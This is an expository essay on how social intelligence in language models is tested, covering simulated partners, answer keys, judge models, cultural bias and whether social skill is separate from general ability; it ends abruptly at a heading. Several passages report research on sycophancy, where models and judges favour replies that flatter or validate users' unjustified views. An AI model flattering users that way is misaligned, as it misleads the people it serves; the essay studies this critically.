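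A model's overall rating also may not reflect how well it handles each type of scene. Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for each type and found that the rankings often differed. These differences aren't just noise, because within types such as conflict, friendship, family and romance, the ranking stayed much the same when they split the scenes into two halves. Rankings for workplace, neighbour and business scenes resembled the ranking for conflict, but many of those scenes are about conflicts. Someone choosing a model for a dating coach would do better to look at the results for romantic scenes than at the overall rating.

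The team has a possible conflict of interest. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, and an Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the scenes. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max, came second. Models from the same family may continue these scenes better because the style is close to their own. But a large advantage should have helped the other Qwen models too, and Qwen3-32B came near the bottom, while Qwen3.5-397B did much worse than Qwen3-Max despite matching it on tests of problem-solving. The voters also didn't know which models they were judging. Having another company's model write half the scenes would be a simple way to settle whether Qwen models had an advantage.

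The choice of scenes may matter more than who wrote them. The researchers sampled realistic scenes as often as "user-centred" ones, which are meant to entertain, such as a romance between a palace maid and a crown prince. A model's rating therefore partly reflects how well it writes light fiction. The researchers also filtered out most scenes involving serious illness, suicide, childhood abuse or major betrayal. That is understandable when people have to read thousands of scenes, but the ratings therefore provide hardly any evidence about the situations that matter most to a counselling service.

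### What a simulated partner leaves out

A test needs a conversation partner to show what happens after a reply, and a model is the cheapest one available. A model can play Zane, who is selling a phone to Giselle, thousands of times, but it has no real stake in the sale. If Zane accepts $440, which is $170 below his target, nobody is short of rent money as a result. His resentment is only a judge's interpretation of the transcript, and he can't refuse to deal with Giselle next month or warn his friends about her.

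A partner with nothing at stake might give in too easily, especially if its training has made it agreeable. The limited evidence from SOTOPIA doesn't show this. People averaged 5.95 for goal completion against GPT-4 and 6.15 against each other, so GPT-4 wasn't an easier opponent. But those people were also playing parts, so the comparison shows whether a model can stand in for a human role-player, but not whether either behaves like someone selling his own phone.

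Simulated partners also have very little shared history. In SOTOPIA, friends can read each other's profiles except for the secrets, while strangers see nothing. GPT-4 wrote background stories for the relationships, but Zhou and colleagues didn't use them in their experiments, so friends know each other's jobs and values but have no memories in common. Alex and Jamie have years of shared memories, and Alex may know that Jamie jokes when he is worried, or that he hated the last person who gave him career advice. If the simulated partner doesn't know such things either, a model that gives generally sensible replies is not at a disadvantage for not knowing them.

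Some researchers have tried to give the characters a shared past. *SocialVeil* (2026) describes Lifelong-SOTOPIA, which links episodes through memory to see whether characters behave consistently over time. An early lie or insult can then have consequences later. But the two models still generate this history themselves, and it goes back only to the first episode.

Timing is the hardest part to simulate in text. SOTOPIA's characters speak in strict rotation and can't interrupt each other. Zhou and colleagues accept that timing is an important social skill, but point out that characters can choose to do nothing on their turn, so with enough turns the format can represent any conversation with proper turn-taking. However, it represents the order in which people speak and not how long they pause, so answering "Are you all right?" at once looks the same as answering after three seconds. The person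 who asked may learn more from that timing than from the words.

Gestures also lose their timing in text, so a text conversation can't test Goleman's synchrony. A model can write that its character nods, but the partner reads this only after finishing a line. To test synchrony, researchers would need live video and a partner who can hesitate, interrupt and look away.

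## Who decides which social response is right

A teacher can prove that 17 × 6 is 102, whatever the class thinks. Nobody can prove what Alex should say when Jamie mentions answering emails at two in the morning. A test of social intelligence still needs a scoring key, the rule or reference answers that decide which response counts as right. Conzelmann and Goerke (2015), in *Expert and Target Scoring*, describe three keys that psychologists use:

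- *Consensus scoring*: the right response is the one most people choose.
- *Expert scoring*: the right response is the one a panel of specialists prefers.
- *Target scoring*: the person in the scene reports what he thought or felt, and the right answer is the one that matches his report.

Tests of language models also use two others:

- *Outcome scoring*: a response is right if it achieves a stated result.
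- *Judge-model scoring*: a language model grades the response.

### One scene, five scores

Suppose that Jamie is a real person and that Alex has four possible replies. He can take Jamie's side ("They're exploiting you"), ask how he is coping, offer him a job, or suggest that they forget about work for an hour. These invented scores, each out of 1, show how far the keys can diverge:

| Alex's reply | 100 people | Ten counsellors | Jamie's own report | Weekend work ends within a month | Judge model |
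|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Jamie's side | .50 | .10 | 0 | 0 | .80 |
| Asks how he is coping | .30 | .80 | 0 | 0 | .90 |
| Offers him a job | .15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | .50 |
| Drops the subject | .05 | .10 | 1 | 0 | .30 |

In the first two columns, each reply's score is the share of people who chose it. Most of the counsellors want Alex to ask a question, but Jamie was hoping for an hour without talking about work. Only the job offer gets Jamie out of working weekends. A model that asks how Jamie is coping could therefore be rated excellent, mediocre or useless, depending on the answer key.

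The scores in the outcome column also depend on which outcome the tester picks. If the tester checked whether the two men were still friends a year later, the job offer might score 0.

### What a majority can show

The case for consensus scoring has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Social skill consists of fitting in with shared norms.
2. The answer most people give reveals those norms.
3. So the most popular answer is the most skilful one.

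The first premise works well for etiquette. Whether a dinner guest should bring a gift depends on what people expect, so it makes sense to ask them. The premise works badly for questions about what Jamie feels, because most onlookers may guess wrong. It also fails when the shared norm is bad. If everyone in an office laughs at a trainee's accent, a colleague who doesn't join in isn't showing a lack of social skill.

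Consensus scoring goes wrong on hard questions, even if the majority is usually right. Suppose 20% of people notice that Jamie wants to change the subject, while 60% think he wants sympathy. A perceptive test-taker earns .20 and an unperceptive one earns .60. Conzelmann and Goerke point out that the developers can't identify the hard questions, since the popular answer is right by definition. A model that understood people better than most people do would score lower than one that imitated the average person.

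How much the choice between consensus and target scoring matters depends on the test. In two studies of the Magdeburg test, with 317 people in all, consensus scores correlated at .61 to .82 with scores based on the targets' own reports. On another test, which measured emotion recognition, the correlation was .02. Conzelmann and Goerke suggest that the majority judged the Magdeburg targets well because the recordings contained clear cues, such as tone of voice, and because the developers had picked open people whom they knew well.

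The second premise also requires choosing which people to ask. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The voters had decided against the poster in all 2,000 cases, so a model that endorsed the poster's behaviour disagreed with them. But *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of sycophancy that uses the same forum, warns that the verdicts may reflect the views of Reddit's particular users. Earlier research found that voters clear posters disproportionately often, while other critics think they are too harsh. The voters are also strangers to the people involved and have heard only one side of the conflict.

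*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) says that posts on this Reddit forum typically lack a clear consensus. Researchers can choose posts with clear verdicts, but those verdicts still reflect only the opinions of the Reddit users who voted.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model contradicts itself if it sides with both people in the same conflict. A tester can check for this without knowing who was right, by presenting the conflict from each side and comparing the model's answers. This check won't catch a model that consistently sides with the wrong person.

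*Social Arena* also uses majority vote, but its voters follow instructions. Wang and colleagues told them to prefer empathetic and persuasive replies in general, to mark down compromises that make a character look weak and cause trouble later, and to be careful about empathising with someone who has cheated or stolen. These rules are reasonable, but they are the research team's norms, so the votes aren't simply a record of what ordinary people prefer.

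### What experts add

A panel of experts may notice what most people miss. But an expert key works only if some people understand social situations better than others and the test's developers can identify them. The first condition is plausible, but the second is a problem because identifying those people seems to require the test that the developers are trying to build.

In practice, developers choose experts by profession and reputation. Conzelmann and Goerke used 18 psychologists who worked in personnel selection, 15 of them in aviation, all nominated by the test's developers. They note that experts can think in stereotypes or favour people who resemble them. With enough experts, the panel's average may also move towards the majority view among ordinary people, which would remove the reason for using an expert panel.

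If experts are to decide which response is right, they should at least agree with each other. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Median agreement was moderate, with a kappa of .58. Agreement was .76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, but only .29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. Experts agree more easily on things they can point to, such as a question.

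Experts also have trouble agreeing about flattery. In *What Users Cannot See*, two clinically trained raters agreed at .80 on how much a reply soothed the user, but at only .40 on how much it endorsed the user's view of events. An expert answer key is therefore less dependable for flattery, which is one of the main faults testers want to detect.

Models often agree with experts more than ordinary people do. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was .60, compared with .20 for crowdworkers. Some of this gap looks like better judgement. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings by treating his trouble as something everyone has. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. The other three thought it validated his feelings, encouraged him to say more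 or showed understanding.

But the model may simply have been closer to textbook advice. It had probably been trained on a great deal of counselling material, and its prompt included worked examples, while most of the crowdworkers had little or no training. On six of the nine qualities they rated, the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd (a median of .33) than with the experts (.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both the support-seekers and the crowd may just have been generous, and the crowd did give higher average marks than the experts on 18 of 21 qualities.

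The agreement shows that a model can apply a professional standard fairly consistently, which is useful for checking thousands of replies, but not that the replies experts prefer help people more. To find that out, researchers would have to follow up with the people who received the replies and check whose ratings predicted how those people fared.

### Asking the person in the scene

Baumgarten, Süß and Weis (2015), in *The Cue Is the Key*, tested whether people taking the target-scored Magdeburg test were reading the person in the recordings or guessing from the situation. They gave 126 people the social cues, the background information, or both, and found that the cues mattered more.

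A trustworthy target key takes a lot of work. Conzelmann and Goerke describe a similar video test, whose developers filmed two trainee pilots chosen partly for their openness. Each trainee answered questions about his scenes, such as how difficult he had found it to give another trainee feedback. A friend who had been present for most of the scenes answered as he thought the trainee would. The developers dropped a question if the two disagreed, if the trainee's answer didn't fit the cues in the video, or if the trainee answered differently when he later took the test himself.

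This makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes any question where a trainee felt something that even a close friend missed. Such questions might have been the best way to identify an unusually perceptive test-taker.

The researchers gave the test to 529 applicants for pilot training. When they scored the same answers with both the trainees' key and the experts' key, the two sets of scores correlated at .47. A smaller group of 132 took the test twice, once answering as the trainee would and once giving their own view as observers. When the researchers scored each sitting with its matching key, the two sets of scores correlated at only about .2.

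Conzelmann and Goerke suggest that the two instructions may require different abilities. A simpler possible explanation is that when researchers score one set of answers twice, a careless answer affects both scores, which raises the correlation. The lower figure compares answers that people gave about five months apart. Nobody took the test twice under the same instructions, so the study can't separate these explanations. It also gives little reason to prefer either key, since neither predicted how well applicants led or cooperated in role-plays and group exercises. However, those applicants had already passed one round of selection, so they may have been too similar for a relation to show.

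*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also applied target scoring to language models. It asked 123 social media users in the US to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had other people and five models label the same posts. The study scored their labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the author's emotions and not adding others. Models scored .40, readers of the author's age group, gender and race scored .32, and other readers scored .28. The models' labels were right about as often as people's, but the models found 50% of the authors' emotions, compared with 29% for the demographically similar readers.

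This is better evidence of skill than agreement with experts, because the writers weren't applying a professional standard. Still, .40 is low. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human readers match people's self-reported emotions only about half the time on another dataset. Some texts may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the writer's emotion. The writers may also have misjudged or misreported their own feelings.

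Target scoring is more useful for questions about understanding than for questions about action. Jamie is a good source on whether he felt doubtful, but he may not be the best judge of whether Alex should have told him an unwelcome truth.

Psychologists at the University of Wuppertal are looking for answer keys that don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Social Understanding*, from the university's Chair for Methods and Psychological Assessment, calls finding and justifying the correct response one of the major challenges for tests of social understanding. One solution is to derive the answers from a theory of emotion, as the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding does, but their accuracy then depends on the theory's.

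The group prefers a logical method, the Acquisition-Application task design, which the Chair's *Emotional Intelligence / Emotional Understanding* says can cover almost any aspect of interpersonal behaviour. Test-takers first learn something and then apply it. For example, they might see from several episodes that a woman withdraws when people praise her in public but not in private, and then predict her reaction to a speech in her honour. The answer follows from the episodes, but this makes the question more like an ordinary reasoning problem, and tests of social intelligence already have trouble showing that they measure anything other than reasoning.

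### Judging by results

Outcome scoring still depends on opinion, because somebody has to decide what the outcome would have been. In a script from *SocialEval*, three bullies corner a boy in a school toilet and demand money. If he hands it over, he gets away for the time being. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him and take the money anyway. Screenwriters decided on these consequences, but other bullies might have run off when he mentioned a teacher.

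In a game, the rules determine who wins. *SocialGym* (2026) had models play 22 social games and had a judge model score every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. In the 18 competitive games, the judge gave the more successful player the higher score in 92.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But the judge could see the results in the transcript, so this doesn't show that it could recognise good play without knowing who won.

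A player can also win a game without acting wisely. Players lost no marks for deceiving each other, since deception was part of the games, but it would count heavily against Alex in the café.

### Models as judges

The clearest evidence against using models as judges is still the *Social Arena* comparison by Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each matched the experts' verdicts only 43–45% of the time, while a human annotator matched them 84% of the time. With four possible verdicts, guessing would have matched 25% of the time. Each model's figure is based on 152 cases and has a standard error of about four points, so the differences between the models are not meaningful, but the gap between the models and the human annotator is far too large to be chance.

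The judges' reasons were even further from the experts'. They matched in 16–25% of cases, compared with 76% for the human annotator.

The figure for human agreement with the experts comes from annotators who had studied the team's guidelines and worked examples. The team also threw out batches from annotators who failed too many checks. Untrained people would probably agree with the experts less often, and a judge model might agree more often if it were given the same examples.

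Other studies are more favourable to judge models. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), a judge model counted inconsistent and uncooperative behaviours in 36 conversations. Its counts correlated with people's at .55 and .59, while people's counts correlated with each other's at .52 and .44. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated societies, reports an agreement of .83 between judge models and graduate linguists, where 1 is perfect.

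The *Sentipolis* figure is less impressive than it looks because it pools ratings of several qualities. Agreement on any single quality was at most .73. If people and models both rate one quality high and another low, pooling counts this as agreement, even if they disagree about which replies are better.

Judges also do worse on some qualities than on others. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for ethical guidance correlated at only .34 with those of trained annotators. In *EmplifAI* (2026), which covers empathetic medical dialogues in Japanese, a judge gave one model at least 4.97 out of 5 on all seven qualities, though human raters didn't think it was perfect. When nearly every reply gets full marks, the scores can't show which replies are better.

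In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why judges do better on defined qualities than on overall verdicts. They had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity. When two judges disagreed about which reply was better overall, they still agreed on 86% of the single-quality comparisons. In one case, 19 judges all agreed on which of two home-workout plans was more specific, but split 11 to 8 on which was better. The judges weighed the qualities differently; Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

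The 86% figure excludes two judges that strongly favoured replies in one position, and all comparisons in which a judge's choice changed when the replies swapped places. Agreement was lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64%). Still, seven human raters showed a similar pattern. This suggests that part of the disagreement over Alex's reply is about whether kindness matters more than candour, rather than about what the reply is like. A more capable judge wouldn't remove that disagreement, so the tester has to state the priorities.

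Using several judges helps with their individual quirks but can't remove a bias they all share, such as the one Contreras found. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) rescored SOTOPIA conversations with two additional judges. The scores changed, but all three judges put the same training method ahead. Their agreement is reassuring, though nobody had checked the additional judges against people on this test.

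### Rewarding agreement

Judges may also share a preference for agreeable replies, and people can have it too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined replies to users who made unjustified moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, they preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 23 percentage points. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, the less validating answer was preferred more often, by 2 points. The two projects gave people different examples and instructions, so nationality may not explain the difference. Still, an answer key based on Chatbot Arena would reward validating replies that a key based on the other dataset would slightly penalise.

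Ordinary raters may also fail to notice when a reply endorses the user's view. In *What Users Cannot See*, they spotted only 18 of 30 endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. They found friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user's view more.

A judge's instructions can make a model too agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* trained a small model with judges told to reward qualities such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play those qualities down. The effect was modest, and the researchers chose those qualities because they were likely to produce it.

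Scoring by outcome can favour different responses than scoring by warmth. *SocialEval* examined scenes in which people reached the goal and models failed. At the points where their choices differed, Llama 3.1 70B chose positive behaviour 65% of the time and people 38%. A judge looking for warmth might have preferred the model's choices. DeepSeek-R1 was close to people, at 39%, so not all models show this pattern.

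Testers trying to catch sycophancy can also penalize tact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments telling Reddit users they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the user's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the new versions scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Even participants who thought the user was in the wrong generally preferred the tactful versions.

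A response can be tactful without being flattering, as in "I can see why you were angry, but you shouldn't have read her messages." An answer key can score the verdict and the manner separately. In the café example, one mark would cover whether Alex tells Jamie what he really thinks, and another whether he says it in a way Jamie can bear to hear.

### Whose norms

All five keys depend on culture to some extent. *ELEPHANT* covers only English and draws on theories of "face", a person's public self-image, that critics consider Western and individualistic. If Alex offers Jamie a job in front of strangers, one group of voters might find it generous and another humiliating. Readers in Li and colleagues' study did slightly better with writers of their own age group, gender and race, so it matters who supplies the answers even within one country.

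*SocialEval* has Chinese and English versions of the same scripts. People reached their goals 62% of the time in Chinese and 55% in English. This gap could be due to chance, because 20 students each answered only 14 questions of this kind. Even with 280 answers in each language, the difference would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

The models' results are more consistent, with all 19 doing worse in English, including GPT-4 (44.5% in Chinese and 42.2% in English) and Llama 3.1 70B (36.9% and 34.2%). Weak English is unlikely to explain this for American models. GPT-4o translated the scripts from the original Chinese, and professional translators reviewed the result. The translation may have lost some hints, or the successful endings may depend on Chinese expectations about teachers, fathers and bosses that are easier to recognise in Chinese. Scripts written in English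 and translated into Chinese would help separate these explanations. If models then did better in English, the original language of the scripts would matter more than the language of the test.

*Social Arena* could provide more direct evidence because about half of its annotators are native English speakers and half are native Chinese speakers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may bias the votes. Calculating ratings separately for each group would show whether the groups prefer different models. A company choosing a chatbot for customers in Shanghai or Chicago could then use the more relevant ratings.

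## Whether social intelligence is a separate ability in language models

Xu and colleagues compared the SESI scores of 13 models with their scores on nine academic tests. They concluded that social intelligence in models is distinct from academic intelligence and deserves separate study. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Models' social scores correlate only weakly with their academic scores.
2. A weak correlation shows that the tests measure different abilities.
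3. So social intelligence needs its own tests and its own training.

### The correlations in SESI's results

MMLU, one of the nine academic tests, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Across 12 of the models (all but Mistral 7B), SESI and MMLU scores correlate at .53, the same figure Xu and colleagues report. That correlation isn't obviously weak, since the George Washington test correlated at .54 with an early IQ scale and critics counted that kind of overlap against the test.

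The correlation of .53 between SESI and MMLU also includes davinci, whose SESI score of 0.4% was almost certainly due to a formatting failure. Davinci scored 34% on MMLU, higher than three other models, so including it weakens the correlation. Without davinci, the correlation is .65. The table shows how SESI correlates with all nine tests.

| Academic test | 12 models | Without davinci |
|---|---|---|
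| MMLU (exam questions) | .53 | .65 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | .75 | .71 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | .53 | .57 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | .43 | .53 |
| RACE-h (reading exam) | .73 | .79 |
| DROP (reading with reasoning) | .76 | .53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | .66 | .69 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | .59 | .73 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common errors) | .63 | .61 |

Removing one model changes the correlation with DROP from the highest in the table to one of the lowest. With so few models, any of these figures could be far from the true value. To see how far, a researcher can convert *r* to

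z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3) for *n* models. For an *r* of .53 and 12 models, z is .59 and its standard error is .33. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from −.06 to .85. Without davinci, the interval runs from .09 to .90. Social and academic scores might therefore be almost unrelated or very closely related. It would take about 130 independent models to estimate a correlation of .65 to within about .1.

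Xu and colleagues' main point is that SESI correlates less with the academic tests than those tests do with each other. This is true on average, but the difference is small. Across the 12 models, the average correlation is .75 among the academic tests and .62 between those tests and SESI. DROP, one of the nine academic tests, has an average correlation of .68 with the other eight, and nobody takes that as evidence that it measures a separate kind of intelligence.

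Some of the MMLU scores are also doubtful. Vicuna 33B scored 24.7%, about what it would get by guessing, and two of the Llama 2 models scored 26% and 29%. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) lists MMLU scores of 59%, 46% and 54% for the same three models. The low scores may be formatting failures like davinci's. Using Paech's figures for the seven models that appear in both studies raises the correlation between SESI and MMLU to .76 if davinci is included and leaves it at .65 if davinci is excluded. Reasonable choices about how to handle the two kinds of faulty data can therefore move the correlation from .53 to .76.

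### Other reasons for a weak correlation

Even a correlation that really was weak wouldn't prove that two abilities are different. Low reliability hides part of the true relation, an effect called *attenuation*. The expected result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Suppose that social and academic ability in models truly correlate at .90. If the social test has a reliability of .50 and the academic test .95, the observed correlation will be about .90 × √(.50 × .95) = .62, and a researcher who ignored reliability could easily mistake one ability for two. SESI's average correlation with the academic tests is also .62.

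SESI is probably more reliable than this. Without davinci, the models' scores have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, and the error from having only 500 questions is about 2.2 points. This implies a reliability of at least 1 − 2.2² ÷ 7.7² = .92. With that reliability, a true correlation of .90 would still appear as about .84, so a lack of questions can't explain much of the gap. The wording of the prompt might explain more, since changing the persona often changed a model's SESI score by several points, and the .92 doesn't account for this variation. Scores for SESI's separate abilities are also less reliable, because each depends on only 100 questions.

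A narrow range of models has a similar effect. Say that social and academic scores correlate at .90 across all models, and a researcher tests only leading ones, whose academic scores vary 30% as much. The expected correlation falls to

(.90 × .30) ÷ √(1 − .90² + .90² × .30²) = .53.

Height explains less of the difference between players in a league where everyone is tall, and tests that cover only the latest models have the same problem. SESI doesn't, because its models range from davinci to GPT-4.

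Differences in format can also lower the correlation between a social test and an academic one. If only the social test is multiple choice, a model that writes a paragraph instead of choosing an option will lose marks on that test but not on the academic one.

### Models that do well on one kind of test only

Wang and colleagues also conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", which would mean a correlation near zero. In *Social Arena*, GLM-5 did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen3.5-397B did much worse than Qwen3-Max, although the models in each pair were comparable on science, coding and agentic tests.

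Two pairs of models can't show that social intelligence is a separate ability, and *Social Arena* doesn't report a correlation between social and academic scores. Mismatches between the two scores are common even when the abilities are closely related. If the scores correlated at .80, two models with identical academic scores would still differ by at least one standard deviation in social scores about 24% of the time. *Social Arena* has 105 pairs of models, so finding two such examples isn't surprising. The ranking as a whole looks more like a positive relation, since three smaller models came last.

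GPT-4's failure to beat GPT-3.5 on SESI is a similar exception, and GPT-3.5's part in writing the test may explain it.

The reversed ranking on communication in *NICE* is even weaker evidence. It is based on only five models, and Qi and colleagues compared communication with the total *NICE* score, which is itself a social score, rather than with a measure of academic ability.

### An emotional test that tracks academic ability

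Paech's own test, EQ-Bench, suggests the opposite. It has 60 questions about short, tense dialogues. In one, Cecilia accuses Brandon, a critic, of dissecting art like a corpse, and Brandon tells her that anyone who can't take criticism is in the wrong industry. The model rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel at the end. Its score depends on how close its ratings are to the developer's.

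Across 16 models, EQ-Bench scores correlated with MMLU scores at .97. The two sets of scores therefore share about 94% of their variance, which leaves very little for a separate emotional ability to explain. Paech considers the high correlation a success because one aim was a short test that could stand in for broad intelligence, but it also means that the test fails to measure emotional understanding separately from general ability.

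EQ-Bench also correlated only weakly with SECEU, an earlier test with a very similar task. Paech blames SECEU's design. The test treats the average human answer as correct and requires models to divide exactly ten points among four emotions, which small models often fail to do. SECEU also ranked Curie, a small early model, close to GPT-3.5. These are good reasons to distrust SECEU, but EQ-Bench still lacks support from another test of the same ability. EQ-Bench correlates highly with an academic test and weakly with a similar social test, the same pattern that discredited the George Washington test.

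SESI offers another comparison, because ten models took both it and EQ-Bench. For these models, using Paech's MMLU scores where available, the correlations are:

- EQ-Bench with MMLU: .93
- SESI with MMLU: .72
- EQ-Bench with SESI: .73

If the two social tests had nothing in common beyond what MMLU measures, they would correlate at about .93 × .72 = .67. They correlate at .73, but with ten models the difference could easily be chance, so the two tests provide almost no evidence of a shared social ability.

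### Why models aren't like a sample of people

All these calculations treat each model as a separate case, as a psychologist would treat each student in a study. But models are less independent than students, because developers make some of them by copying another model and training it further. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models aren't independent of each other, because developers train them on similar data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and sometimes on text that other models wrote.

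Many of the 13 models in Xu and colleagues' sample are closely related. Six are from OpenAI, three are Llama 2 models from Meta, two are from Mistral, and two are Vicuna models, whose developers further trained Meta's earlier LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. Such relationships aren't always public, but researchers can sometimes detect them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the weights of 21 models and correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs.

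Related models provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose that 12 models belong to four families of three, and that half of the variation in scores is between families. As a rough guide, they are worth about

12 ÷ (1 + 2 × .5) = 6

independent models. With six models, the confidence interval around a correlation of .65 would run from −.34 to .96. One remedy is to resample whole families instead of single models when calculating the interval.

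Models also differ for different reasons than people do. Much of the variation between models comes from their size, their training data and how much their developers spent. A developer with a larger budget can buy better mathematics problems and better examples of conversation, which raises scores in both areas even if the two abilities have nothing in common inside the model. A high correlation between the two scores across models is therefore weak evidence that one ability produces both.

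If some companies train their models mainly for programming and others mainly for companionship, social and academic scores may also become less correlated across models, even if each kind of training improves both. Correlations across models therefore partly reflect companies' training priorities, and can change when those priorities change.

### The general factor

Factor analyses of models' scores usually find one strong factor that influences every test, much like general intelligence in people. An early exception, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors across 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that comprehension correlated with reasoning at .51 and with the logarithm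 of model size at .70.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. But a statistical model with only that factor didn't fit well, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a weaker factor covering knowledge, reading and writing. A strong general factor can therefore exist alongside narrower abilities.

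Later studies found a general factor at least as strong. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in ten tests across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only five tests and 19 models. It also reports a correlation of just .04 between a coding test and a hard knowledge test, so not all academic tests are strongly correlated with each other.

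*One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) is the newest of these analyses and covers recent leading models. Its first component accounts for 79.4% of the variation. To decide how many factors to keep, the study used *parallel analysis*, which compares each component with what random numbers would produce. The first component captured 9.53 times the variation in a single test, while random data rarely exceeded 1.79 times. No other component passed the comparison.

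A social factor could still exist. These studies were about general capability, and a factor analysis can find a social factor only if the data include several social tests. If a social test loaded .80 on the general factor, that factor would explain 64% of its variation. With a reliability of .92, another 28% would be neither general ability nor noise, and some of that could be social. Researchers would also need to find the same social factor in other groups of models. *BenchScope* (2026) divided the models that had taken a coding test into subsets and found that only the two strongest components appeared consistently across them.

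### The closest anyone has come to a decisive test

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 tests and kept the 48 tests that ranked models reliably enough. They then asked whether tests of the same ability agreed more closely than tests of different abilities.

Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, often ranked models about as similarly as tests of the same ability did. For example, a reasoning test agreed about as closely with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test. Desai and colleagues checked this by hiding a fifth of the models' answers and using the rest to predict whether each hidden answer was right. They compared predictions that gave each model a single ability score for both tests with predictions that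 gave it a separate score for each test. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, separate scores improved prediction accuracy by only .011, on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two reasoning tests, the improvement was .016.

The method can detect a real difference, such as the one between safety tests that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and those that measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and scoring the two kinds separately improved prediction by .062.

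Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two tests would agree from whether they shared a format and whether they were meant to measure the same ability. A shared format had about twice the effect of a shared ability. The clearest division was between tests graded by a judge model and all the others. A low correlation between a judged conversation test and a multiple-choice mathematics exam might therefore only reflect the use of a judge.

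Social intelligence wasn't among the abilities in the study, but one of the tests, BBQ, uses social situations. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may say John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a question about people can measure mostly reasoning.

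To find out whether this is true of social intelligence in general, researchers would need to test several abilities, each in the same set of formats. For example, they could test social awareness, social facility, factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning, each through multiple choice, written answers and conversation. In a conversation about mathematics, two partners could each have half of the information needed to solve a problem. The same graders should mark the written answers and conversations for all four abilities, so that differences between graders aren't mistaken for differences between abilities.

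Researchers would need to collect the 12 scores for each of perhaps a hundred models from dozens of families, testing each model on several versions of the prompts. They could then check whether general ability and format explain all the scores, or whether adding a factor shared only by the social tests clearly improves the fit. If it does, and does so again in families left out of the first analysis, that would be strong evidence for a separate social ability. If it doesn't improve the fit, the social tests would appear to measure general ability applied to people, which is what Wechsler thought social intelligence was.

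Nobody seems to have used the multitrait-multimethod design to test whether social intelligence is a separate ability in language models. Researchers have used it on models mainly to study personality. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used it to compare two personality questionnaires, and Contreras compared the traits in a new questionnaire with those in an established one across 25 models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the design for testing models more generally, with direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the methods. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, though, agreement between paraphrases is closer to reliability than to validity.

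Desai and colleagues released their models' answers, so part of the work is already done. A team could give several social tests to the same models and compare the results with the existing academic scores. This would not measure conversation, because all the tests in the collection are single-turn, but it would give a far better estimate than 12 or 13 models can.

### What would follow for testing and training

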